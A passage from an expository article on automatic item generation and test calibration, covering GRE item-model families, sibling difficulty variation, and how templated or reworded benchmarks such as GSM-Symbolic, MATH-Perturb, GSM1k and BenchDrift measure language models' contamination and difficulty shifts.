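Luo and Yang conclude that the loss is acceptable, since a test on predicted difficulties needs only a few more items and the test maker can save much or all of the cost of trying items out. Whether "a few" is accurate depends on the row. A calibrated test needs about 22 items to reach an error of 0.4, so 19 more would nearly double its length. Embretson's σ of about 0.9 lies between the second and third rows, which suggests her test would need about nine more items. Her features explained 61% of the variance, which seems to put the test near the top row, but the comparison by σ is probably fairer because the bank in the simulation had a wider spread of difficulties than hers. Nine extra items may be acceptable if the alternative is to calibrate hundreds.

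The simulated errors at 60% are also somewhat larger than the error of about 0.42 that simple averaging would imply. An adaptive test uses the difficulties both to choose items and to score answers, so a wrong prediction can also lead the test to give a person an item that is badly matched to their ability.

Luo and Yang's simulation made each item's error independent of the others, so it could not show the effect of shared errors. They report that a real bank of mental rotation items gave consistent results. Embretson's matrix items, however, shared much of their error with others of the same structure. If a 30-item test used only six structures, and all items from a structure shared the same error of 0.9 logits, the average error would be 0.9/√6, or 0.37 logits, instead of the 0.16 for independent errors. Adding items would not reduce an error common to the whole test. If a new drawing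 program made every item half a logit harder, everyone's estimated ability would fall by half a logit.

When items with the same structure share errors, the test maker could calibrate them by trying out only a few from each structure and applying their average difficulty to the rest. In the simulation, using one calibrated difficulty per family reduced the error at 60% only slightly, from 0.446 to 0.431, because the families had no shared errors to correct. This method should help considerably more with items like Embretson's, where structure accounted for 88% of the possible improvement in fit and the features for only 48%.

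## Cloned mathematics items for the GRE

Around 2000, Educational Testing Service (ETS) tried something close to calibrating a few items from each structure and applying their average difficulty to the rest. ETS runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use in admissions. Bejar and colleagues built an experimental version of the GRE's quantitative section in which a computer generated many of the items while the student took the test. They could not calibrate these items in advance, so they assigned each one the difficulty of the template that produced it.

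Bejar and colleagues had no theory like Embretson's for the whole range of GRE mathematics, so they relied on weak theory and started from items whose difficulty ETS already knew.

### A template for map questions

Bejar and colleagues started with a pool of 408 items that ETS had released with its practice software. They turned 147 of these into templates, called item models, choosing items likely to appear often in the adaptive test. They left out sets of questions about a shared table or graph, because inventing credible new data would have taken too much work. Test developers then wrote sample items from each template by hand. They rejected templates whose samples were too similar or seemed to differ noticeably in difficulty, so the first check on difficulty was expert judgement.

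One of the original items states that 1 centimetre on a map represents 30 kilometres. Column A is the distance on the map between two cities that are 2,000 kilometres apart, and Column B is 60 centimetres. The test taker has to decide which column is greater, whether they are equal, or whether there is too little information to tell. Since 2,000 divided by 30 is 66.7, Column A is greater. The item model has these slots:

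| Slot | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Units on the map and on the ground | Inches and miles, or centimetres and kilometres |
| Ground distance for one unit on the map | 30, 60 or 90 |
| Distance between the cities | 2,000 or 4,000 |
| Column B | The correct map distance, rounded down to a multiple of 10 |

The first three slots give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 items. The rule for Column B is a constraint, which makes the value in one slot depend on the others. It keeps Column B slightly below the true map distance, so the correct answer is always Column A.

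Even with this constraint, the comparison is closer in one of the six combinations of numbers. Column B is 90% of the true distance in the other five, but 97.5% in this one. The cities are 4,000 kilometres apart and each centimetre represents 30 kilometres, so the student compares 133.3 with 130. A student who divides exactly would probably not notice the difference, but one who estimates has less room for error.

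### One difficulty for a whole family

If the items in a family, called siblings, differ slightly in difficulty, a single b for all of them is an average. Let β (beta) be the mean of the siblings' difficulties and τ (tau) their standard deviation. τ reflects only differences among siblings, whereas the σ that researchers added to the linear logistic test model reflected every influence on difficulty that the listed features missed.

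A test taker who is about to receive a random sibling has a chance of success equal to the average over the family. The expected response function gives this average for each level of ability:

P(θ) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))), where b varies around β with standard deviation τ

Mislevy, Sheehan and Wingersky (1994), in *Dealing With Uncertainty About Item Parameters*, had used such functions to account for error in estimating a single item's difficulty. They warned that treating such estimates as exact can bias ability scores and make them seem more certain than they are. Bejar and colleagues extended the averaging to cover differences between sibling items.

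Suppose the siblings' difficulties follow a normal distribution with τ = 0.5. The chances of success are then:

| Ability relative to the family mean, θ − β | Sibling 0.5 easier | Sibling at the mean | Sibling 0.5 harder | Average over the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 18% | 28% |
| 0 | 62% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 73% | 62% | 72% |

At θ − β = 1, averaging over the family lowers the chance of success only slightly, from 73% to about 72%, because the easier siblings nearly make up for the harder ones. But a student who gets a sibling one standard deviation harder than the mean has only a 62% chance.

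The averages are slightly closer to 50% than the chances for a sibling at the mean, so the family's curve is flatter than that of a single item. Bejar and colleagues used the three-parameter model, in which a flatter curve means a lower discrimination (a). For each family, they averaged the curves and fitted a three-parameter curve to the result. Scoring with this curve gives each answer less weight, which allows for the uncertainty about which sibling the student received.

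Over a whole test, independent differences in difficulty between siblings largely average out. If all 28 items in the GRE section came from families with τ = 0.5, the standard error of the student's ability estimate would rise only from about 0.38 to 0.39.

Differences in difficulty between siblings can't average out when a test has only one item. Suppose an examination consists of one long problem, and the examiner draws a different sibling for each candidate. Of two equally able candidates with θ − β = 1, one could have an 82% chance of passing and the other 62%. Nearly a third of siblings would be further from the family's mean difficulty than these two. An examiner who needs such an item should calibrate the particular sibling, or at least choose a family with a much smaller τ.

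It also matters whether each person gets a new sibling. If the test maker prints one sibling in a paper test, everyone who takes that edition gets the same error. This could affect comparisons with other editions, but it would not make the edition unfair to anyone taking it.

### The simulation and the trial

Bejar and colleagues first simulated adaptive tests from a pool of 261 ordinary items and the 147 item models. Whenever the algorithm selected an item model, the program drew a sibling from that model's family with its own difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameters. It used these values to determine whether the simulated student answered correctly, but scored the answer with the family's curve.

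They had no data on how much real siblings varied, so they used the variation ETS had found when it calibrated the same GRE items repeatedly with different groups. They chose a best, a medium and a worst case from these records, in which b had standard deviations of about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.58. A unit of b in the GRE's three-parameter model is not exactly a logit, but the medium case is roughly comparable to τ = 0.5.

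In the best case, the standard errors were almost the same as when every item's parameters were known exactly. The other two cases lost some precision, mostly in the middle of the score range. Ability estimates were unbiased in all three. Bejar and colleagues regarded this as fortunate, since a slightly longer test can restore lost precision but bias is harder to correct.

The absence of bias offers only limited reassurance, because the program set each family's mean to the known difficulty of the original item and so tested only the effect of siblings varying around the right value. If a template tended to produce items harder than its original, students who received them would get scores that were too low, and the simulation could not have detected this.

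For the trial with real students, the researchers recruited 282 paid volunteers who had already taken the GRE and obtained usable adaptive test results from 243. Each student answered 28 items, of which 14 to 21 came from item models. The new scores correlated at 0.87 with the students' official GRE scores, which matches the usual correlation when people take the quantitative section twice. This result is especially good because the students' official scores fell in a narrow range, which usually lowers a correlation. Those scores averaged 718 with a standard deviation of 88, compared with 565 and 143 for all GRE takers.

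A correlation does not show whether the generated items were as hard as intended, though. If every item had been harder than its original by the same amount, the students' scores could have fallen while their ranking stayed much the same. Their average did fall, from 718 to 693. Bejar and colleagues attribute the drop to lower motivation and to regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually high scores to score somewhat lower the next time.

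Both explanations are plausible. The researchers also looked at the 71 students who lost more than 50 points and found no pattern in how many generated items they received. But no comparison group took the original items under the same conditions, so the researchers could not rule out a small general increase in difficulty.

A second test compared siblings directly. The researchers generated three siblings from each of 20 other item models and put one on each of three fixed forms, in the same position every time. They randomly assigned 277 students to the forms, about 92 to each. Across the 20 models, item difficulties on any two forms had a correlation between 0.80 and 0.88. Students also spent similar amounts of time on siblings, while the time they spent on items from different models varied widely.

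These correlations give a rough measure of how alike the siblings were. If two forms have the same spread of difficulties, the typical difference between siblings is √(1 − r) times the typical difference between items from different models, where r is the correlation. By this measure, siblings differed 35% to 45% as much as items from different models did. Some of that difference is sampling error, because an estimate of b from 92 students has a standard error of at least 0.2 logits, so even identical items would not have correlated perfectly.

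Bejar and colleagues conclude that the siblings were very similar, which seems fair for the set as a whole. But too few students took each sibling to show that any particular one was as hard as its original. The volunteers were also much stronger at mathematics than most GRE takers, and an awkward number might cause more trouble for weaker students.

GRE verbal items gave a similar result. In *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning*, Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan (2002) found that variants of antonym and analogy questions that ETS had used in real examinations were very similar in difficulty. In a simulation, scoring test takers with one curve for each family of variants, instead of exact parameters for each item, reduced precision by less than 10%.

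### Estimating the variation from answers

Bejar and colleagues had to borrow a value for how much siblings vary in difficulty, but a multilevel model can estimate it from test takers' answers. In such a model, the answers depend on each sibling's difficulty, and the difficulties of siblings in a family follow a distribution with that family's mean and spread.

A simplified example shows why this works even when few people see each item. Suppose a family has 50 siblings and 20 people answer each one. The estimate of any one sibling's b has a standard error of at least 0.45, which is too large to be much use. If the 50 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.67, their variance is 0.45, and sampling error accounts for about 0.20 of it. The remaining 0.25 is the variance between siblings, so τ is about 0.5. The family mean has a standard error of only 0.67/√50, or about 0.09, so the test maker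 can estimate it well despite knowing little about any one sibling.

Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, developed a model of this kind. It estimates a separate distribution of item parameters for every family, so one family can be more uniform than another. In their procedure for adaptive tests, the computer first selects the best family for the student's estimated ability and then picks one of its items at random. They checked the calibration and the procedure in simulations based on items from the Law School Admission Test.

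*Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions* (Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson, 2003) uses a model proposed by Glas and van der Linden to estimate each item family's expected response function. A test maker can then use that function to score a new item from the family without calibrating the item itself. *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2005) describes several ways to check how alike the items from one item model are. Sinharay and Johnson thought that scoring tests built from item models still needed more research.

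A test maker could also ignore the variation and treat all siblings as one item. Lathrop and Cheng (2016) simulated this in *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*. Estimates of people's ability were largely unaffected, but estimates of the items' properties became biased in predictable ways. The simpler method may therefore be adequate for only ranking test takers, but checking whether difficulty has stayed fixed requires a model that includes the variation.

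Most of this early work used simulations or fairly small trials. Attali (2018), in *Automatic Item Generation Unleashed*, evaluated a much larger low-stakes adaptive mathematics test, with many item models and a very large number of randomly generated items. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, list it among studies where siblings varied enough that the statistical model needed a random effect for each item. In such a model, τ is greater than zero, so the family's b is not exact for every sibling.

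Sonnleitner and colleagues also tested item models, using 612 picture-based mathematics items from 48 models and answers from 35,058 pupils in Luxembourg. The item writers had treated the problems' settings as incidentals, features that should not affect difficulty. Difficulty depended mainly on the features the writers had expected to matter, but the setting also had an effect, especially in the early grades. Some differences were related to pupils' cultural background even after allowing for how well they knew the language, so the same change of picture can affect difficulty for one group of children but not for another.

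Results were more favourable for university exercises. *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty* (Chen, Zilles and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 300 item generators from four science and engineering courses over two years. In most of them, the choice of values had no significant effect on difficulty. This suggests that large differences were not typical, though a small difference can go undetected when few students answer each version.

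### When students know the template

A family's calibration can go out of date, because later test takers who have seen or practised on one of its items may find the others easier. Generating another item from the same template does not solve this problem.

In the ETS study *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items*, Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004) gave 406 undergraduates two 27-item tests, one straight after the other. The first test had six versions, and everyone took the same second test. For each item on the second test, a student had already seen a close variant, an appearance variant or a matched item on the first. A close variant had the same mathematics with different names, numbers or setting. An appearance variant looked similar but required different mathematics. A matched item was a separate question on the same area of mathematics, in the same format and of about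 the same difficulty.

The researchers divided the second test into three sets of nine items. These are the average numbers of correct answers, adjusted for ability:

| Seen on the first test | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched items | 6.92 | 5.72 | 5.23 |
| Close variants | 6.73 | 6.19 | 5.65 |
| Appearance variants | 6.32 | 5.04 | 4.83 |

Close variants raised scores in sets B and C by nearly half an item out of nine. If everyone within each group is assumed to have the same ability, this gain means the items were about 0.2 logits easier. In set A, close variants gave no advantage over matched items. Half the students also received explanations of the questions they had got wrong, but these had no significant effect.

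A shift of 0.2 logits is small, but it came from seeing a single sibling item shortly before. Morley and colleagues did not test the effect of weeks of coaching on a known template. They advise test makers to assume that coaching schools would teach item models if a test relied on them.

Some of what students learn this way has little to do with mathematics. Morley and colleagues imagine a family in which the solution is to add the two numbers whenever the question mentions jelly beans. The map template has an even simpler shortcut, since the answer is always Column A. A student who knows this can get all twelve items right without dividing.

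The shortcut would make the item easier and also worse at separating weaker students from stronger ones, because weaker students would gain most. Suppose a fifth of test takers know the shortcut and always answer correctly. Among people with θ − b = 1, the success rate rises from 73% to 78%, as if the item were 0.3 logits easier. Among those with θ − b = −1, it rises from 27% to 42%, as if the item were about 0.7 logits easier. An adaptive test that kept using the old b would overestimate the ability of everyone who knew the shortcut.

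Morley and colleagues suggest mixing in look-alikes that require different mathematics, so that students cannot rely on recognising a template. A look-alike of the map question might state that two cities are both 2,000 kilometres from a third and ask about the distance between the first two. That distance cannot be determined, so a student who automatically chose Column A would be wrong.

But the table shows that students who had seen an appearance variant did worse on the real item than those who had seen a matched item, by 0.4 to 0.7 items out of nine, although the difference in set C was not quite statistically significant. That corresponds to an increase in difficulty of about 0.2 to 0.3 logits. Adding look-alikes can therefore change the difficulty of items whose own wording has not changed, so the test maker would have to calibrate the family again with the look-alikes in use.

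Test makers can also make the siblings less alike. Gierl and Lai report that test developers disparagingly call items from simple templates "clones" or "Franken-items", and that people often think these items are easy to detect. Gierl and Lai describe templates with slots at several levels, which can vary whole phrases as well as single words and numbers. Such templates should be harder to recognise, but with each additional slot the test maker assumes that another feature is incidental, so τ may increase.

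ETS also limited how many variants its developers could make from one original and how many could appear in the same pool. These limits slow the spread of a template among students. To check whether it has spread anyway, a test maker could re-estimate the family's difficulty, β, at intervals and compare it with the difficulty of items that have no variants. If the family becomes easier while the other items stay the same, students have probably learned the template.

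## New names and numbers in school mathematics problems: GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. It became so popular as a benchmark that contamination was likely. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tried to avoid this with item models much like those for the GRE. Newer language models have overtaken the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date. The dispute that followed still offers lessons about method because it concerns the size of the numbers, which most writers of mathematics templates treat as incidental.

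### One hundred templates

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set. In each question they replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave every variable a range of permitted values, and added conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number. A program then generated 50 variants from each template. This made 5,000 questions, or 50 complete sets of 100.

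The sequence of calculations and the wording around the slots stayed the same. The researchers checked that the original numbers met each template's conditions and gave the original answer. They also read ten variants of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks are good at catching nonsensical questions and wrong answer keys, but they don't measure difficulty. To keep difficulty fixed, the researchers relied on choosing numbers close to the originals.

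One template shows how hard that can be. In the original question, someone gets out toys for a nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024) compared the original numbers with the ranges in the published template:

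| Quantity | Original value | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |

The original total and answer both lie outside their ranges, so this template cannot produce the original question. One of its variants has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, which makes the answer 90. The solver still adds three numbers and subtracts the sum from the total, but now has to carry and borrow with larger numbers.

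Mirzadeh and colleagues explain that the numbers grew because they had to widen the ranges slightly to get 50 usable variants of a template, since many combinations of values break its conditions. Anyone who generates many variants under strict conditions is likely to face the same problem.

### What the 2024 study concluded

The researchers tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples before every question. They also made two harder versions of the benchmark by adding one or two clauses to each question. For instance, a question about the price of a long phone call gains a second price cut in one version, and also a discount on large bills in the other. These are some of the scores:

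| Model | Originals | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

The researchers reported that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that language models probably could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

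Part of their evidence came from another version of the benchmark, in which they added a clause that was meant to be irrelevant, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell to 63%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a similar test of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never published, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, of which a model from another company judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses was that officials had later confirmed three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, which could easily change the answer. Scores fell about as much as in 2024 with the full set, but by no more than two points with the 117 approved clauses. Much of the apparent weakness therefore seems to come from questions with more than one reasonable reading.

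### A second look at the score drops

The smaller drops from originals to variants may be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 variant scores with its score on the originals and found a significant difference for nearly every model they plotted, but their test treated the score on the originals as exact.

For a typical model, the 50 variant scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The originals are also just one set of 100 questions, and the score on them would presumably have varied by about 3 points too if the GSM8K writers had chosen other names and numbers. A drop from the original score to the variant average therefore has to reach about 6 points before it is surprising. If the only error counted were the standard error of the variant average, which is 3/√50 or 0.4 points, a drop of one point would count as significant.

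Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions of their critics at ICLR Blogposts, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who truly understands a question will answer it correctly whatever the names are, so even small variation is a sign of weak reasoning. This may be a fair standard for reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the variants are as hard as the originals.

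Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the 25 models. All 20 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and all were fairly small. For each model they fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows for groups of related observations:

log-odds of a correct answer = α + δV + u

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The random effect u has one value per template, which allows for some templates being much harder than others. The 50 variants of a template share the same u, so the regression does not treat them as unrelated questions. The constant α sets the general level, and δ (delta) is the shift in logits from originals to variants.

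In the Rasch model, α + u is the language model's ability minus the difficulty of the original question, and δ is the change in that gap. Like any drop in score on regenerated items, a negative δ can reflect either harder questions or less help from memory. To estimate the uncertainty in δ, the researchers refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random with replacement.

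Scores changed significantly in only 8 of the 20 models. When Długosz and colleagues corrected for having run 20 tests, only phi-2's drop, from 60% to 40%, remained significant.

The new scores sometimes differed greatly from the 2024 ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that gemma-7b's score fell from 50% to 25.6%, but in the new run it fell only from 48% to 47.7%. The 2024 results list the same 25.6%, with the same standard deviation, for a different version of gemma-7b, so someone may have copied a figure into the wrong row. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the disagreements in general may come from changes in the published models and small differences in prompt formatting.

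The new names and numbers may have affected the other 12 models too, since 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, with an average drop of 5.3 points. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would tend to do worse on the variants, though that would itself be a change in difficulty.

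### Measuring the load of larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues then checked whether the numbers had become larger. They collected all the integers written as digits in the originals and in the variants, and compared the two distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of integers at or below any given value. The gap was 0.12. For example, 70% of the integers in the originals might be at or below some value, compared with 58% of those in the variants.

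The shift was highly statistically significant, but the test treated every integer as an independent observation. Integers from variants of the same template are related, so the test probably understates the uncertainty.

To estimate the effect on scores, the researchers gave each question a number load, written γ (gamma). It is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the integers in the text, ignoring signs and counting zero as 1. For a question containing 12 and 5, the load is

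γ = log₁₀ 12 + log₁₀ 5 = 1.08 + 0.70 = 1.78

If the numbers are 120 and 50 instead, it is

γ = log₁₀ 120 + log₁₀ 50 = 2.08 + 1.70 = 3.78

Multiplying a number by ten adds 1 to the load, so the second question's load is exactly 2 higher. The original toy question has a load of 5.1, and the variant with 238 toys has a load of 7.4.

The researchers added this load to the regression for the eight models with significant changes, and it predicted lower accuracy in four of them. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, each extra unit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. Changing 12 and 5 to 120 and 50 would therefore multiply the odds by 0.74², or 0.55. A template would list this change as an incidental, but it would lower an 80% chance of a correct answer to about 69%, a shift of 0.6 logits.

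With the load in the regression, δ estimates the shift between originals and variants that have equally large numbers. The table converts the published odds ratios into logits:

| Model | Shift, δ | Shift with number load held constant | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −1.5 | −1.2 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | −1.1 | −0.5 | No |
| gemma-2b | −0.9 | −0.7 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | −0.8 | −0.9 | Yes |
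| Mathstral-7B | −0.8 | −0.7 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.7 | −0.8 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | −0.7 | −0.5 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.7 | −0.4 | No |

Długosz and colleagues emphasise that four of the eight shifts stopped being significant, but the sizes of the shifts support a more modest claim. Number load accounts for about half of the shift in Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and a good part of it in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The shift in gemma-2b hardly shrank, although it also stopped being significant.

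Better evidence about phi-2 comes from asking it for a short Python program, which the computer then ran. With this method, phi-2 scored 63% on the originals and 67% on the variants. Evidently it had been able to set up the calculations but not to carry them out reliably. Number load no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight models when they answered in code. As with the square root in the lawn problem, large numbers matter much less to a solver with a calculator, so whether number size is an incidental depends on how the test is given.

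How much the number ranges affect difficulty also depends on the solver. ICLR Blogposts estimated how often two models would get all three calculations in the toy template right. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct would succeed 86.6% of the time with smaller ranges that include the original values, compared with 82.1% for the published ranges. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the figures were 99.0% and 98.2%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed number size as an explanation for the large drops. They counted the digits in final answers and found only a modest shift from one- and two-digit answers towards three-digit ones. Models such as Gemma2-9B could add numbers of that size almost perfectly. The versions with one or two extra clauses had about the same spread of digits as the ordinary variants, but models scored far lower on them.

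A rough calculation supports them on that point. In Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K, 98.3% on the variants and 97.1% on the version with two added clauses. If that last version needs six calculations per question and any slip makes the answer wrong, arithmetic errors alone would lower the score to about 84%, but the model scored 42%.

But the argument doesn't settle what caused the smaller drop from originals to variants. With four calculations per question, the same figures allow 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants, which would account for about 2 of the 8 points this model lost. A weaker model could lose more this way. Counting digits in answers also misses larger numbers in the questions, which may cause mistakes other than wrong arithmetic, such as miscopying a number. The versions with extra clauses were meant to be harder, and their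 low scores show that clauses are a strong radical. Number size could still be a weaker one.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal difficulty

A non-significant result can mean either that the difference is small or that there are too few data to detect a large one, so the 12 non-significant results do not prove that the new questions were as hard as the old.

With 100 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The 95% interval is about plus or minus 8 points, wider than most of the drops in dispute. Because each original shares a template with its variants, comparing them directly removes some of this uncertainty, but a lot remains.

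For example, gemma-2-27b-it scored 90% on the originals and 87.6% on the variants, and the difference was not significant. By the published interval, the variants could be anywhere from 2.0 logits harder to 0.6 logits easier than the originals. Even for gemma-7b, whose two scores were almost identical, the interval runs from 0.6 logits harder to 0.5 easier. None of the 20 intervals lies entirely within half a logit of zero.

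To show that two sets of questions are equally hard, the test maker must decide beforehand how large a difference in difficulty is acceptable. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out any difference beyond that margin. In the usual version, at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie inside the margin.

Suppose the margin is 3 points, and a model scores 80% on 1,000 old questions and 79% on 1,000 unrelated new ones. The 90% interval for the change runs from −4.0 to +2.0 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it extends below −3, so the test maker has not shown that the sets are equivalent. With 5,000 questions in each set and the same scores, the interval would run from −2.3 to +0.3, which is within the margin, so the sets would count as equivalent.

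The margin should depend on the purpose of the test. If an evaluator wants to detect a memory advantage of 5 points, new questions that might be 5 points harder are useless for this. Evaluators should choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any data will pass with a wide enough margin. The test takers should be people or models that have seen neither the old items nor the new ones.

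### Small edits that keep or break the method

In *GSM-Symbolic*, every variant was supposed to have the same solution method as its original. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two edited versions of each problem, one that could still be solved by the original method and one that could not. They started with 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students changed the text as little as possible, but each edit had to change the answer.

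In one problem that Huang and colleagues edited, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random as presenters. The task is to find the probability that those three sit side by side. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. With twelve people, the same method would give 12/220, or 3/55.

In the harder version, the three people present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must be neighbours, and so must the second and third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which leaves 20 suitable orders out of 720, or 1/36. A solver who follows the old method still gets 1/12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed this version in 10 of 20 attempts, and in 3 of those 10 it had reduced the problem to the original one.

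These are the scores for some of the 18 models, with the average for all of them:

| Model | Originals | Method kept | Method broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 26% | 29% | 14% |
| Average of 18 models | 54% | 51% | 34% |

Both kinds of edit left the text very close to the original. When Huang and colleagues used each edited problem to search for its original by similarity of meaning, the original nearly always ranked first. Similar text is therefore poor evidence of similar difficulty, whereas a judgement about the method predicted fairly well which scores would fall. The large drop doesn't by itself show that models had memorised the old methods, because the annotators had to make these problems harder. The researchers read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed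 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation.

The versions that kept the method make it easier to separate the effect of memorization from that of added difficulty. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. If the edits had made the problems harder, scores should have fallen on both sets. Across the 18 models, scores fell by an average of 4.2 points on the training problems and 0.1 points on the test problems. In an extreme case, MetaMath-13B's score fell from 32% to 7% on the training problems but rose from 5% to 8% on the test problems.

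This comparison suggests that familiarity caused most of the small drop and that the edits left average difficulty roughly unchanged. The comparison is imprecise because it uses only 115 test problems, and some of those had probably leaked too. It also covers only averages, so some problems could have become easier and others harder.

### New problems matched to the old ones

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, avoided templates altogether. They had people write a new benchmark, GSM1k, whose 1,205 problems resemble those in GSM8K as a group but have no individual originals. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a certain number of solution steps and wrote a new one with the same number. The researchers matched or compared the two sets in five ways, each of which controls for something different:

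| Property | Result | What the match controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of solution steps | The researchers requested the same mix as in GSM8K | Longer or shorter calculations |
| Size of the answer | They discarded problems until the distributions were similar | Larger numbers, as far as these appear in the answer |
| Appearance | People picked the new problem out of five 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance | Differences in style or subject |
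| Human solve rate | People solved 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, against 4.07 old ones | Difficulty for people |
| Scores of older models | Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both | Difficulty for models that cannot have memorised GSM8K |

The first three properties describe difficulty, so matching them helps only if they are the features that affect it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps is a rough guide to difficulty. The answer sizes needed correcting because the writers, like the *GSM-Symbolic* templates, tended to produce larger numbers.

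The last two checks measure difficulty with test takers who had no chance to memorise the old problems, unlike the *GSM-Symbolic* comparison. Both checks are fairly weak. Only 14 people took part in each timed session. If the published spreads are standard deviations between people, the difference between the averages is uncertain by about 0.8 problems either way, or a fifth of the average. The sessions also measured speed more than accuracy. The older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, were poor at mathematics, and a model that can hardly solve any problems will score about the same on a harder set. At a 2% success rate, for example, an increase of half a logit in difficulty lowers the score by less than one percentage point.

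Accuracy fell by up to 8 points from GSM8K to GSM1k, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. People had found the new problems slightly easier, if anything, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the largest drops. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K also tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests memorization.

The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models were good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Because the models scored so high, a small increase in difficulty would also be hard to detect, as with any very strong group of test takers.

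## Rewording that leaves the answer unchanged: BenchDrift

BenchDrift, a method that IBM researchers published in August 2026, rewords a problem but keeps its correct answer, whereas the *GSM-Symbolic* templates changed the names and numbers and left most of the wording alone. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used BenchDrift to reword 1,500 problems and found that eight language models often got a problem right in one wording and wrong in another. They conclude that a benchmark score depends heavily on the wording its authors happened to choose for each problem.

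### How BenchDrift rewords a problem

BenchDrift uses four kinds of rewording:

| Kind | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Wording and style | A polite request, the passive voice, a short story |
| Referential | The names of things | A different name for a person or object |
| Pragmatic | Tone and setting | The same problem in the world of an artist or a farmer |
| Structural | Organisation | Sub-questions, a program-like layout, extra spaces |

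A program first detects features such as numbers and names in the problem and picks rewordings that suit them. One language model, the generator, writes the new versions, and a second, the validator, discards any whose answer has changed. The model under test, called the target, answers the original and every version the validator kept. A fourth model, the judge, marks the answers and accepts equivalent forms such as "a dozen" for 12.

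The validator decides whether someone reading only the new version would reach the original answer. Replacing "30 minutes" with "half an hour" passes, but replacing "8 days" with "72 hours" fails because 8 days is 192 hours. The validator does not check whether the solution steps or the difficulty have changed.

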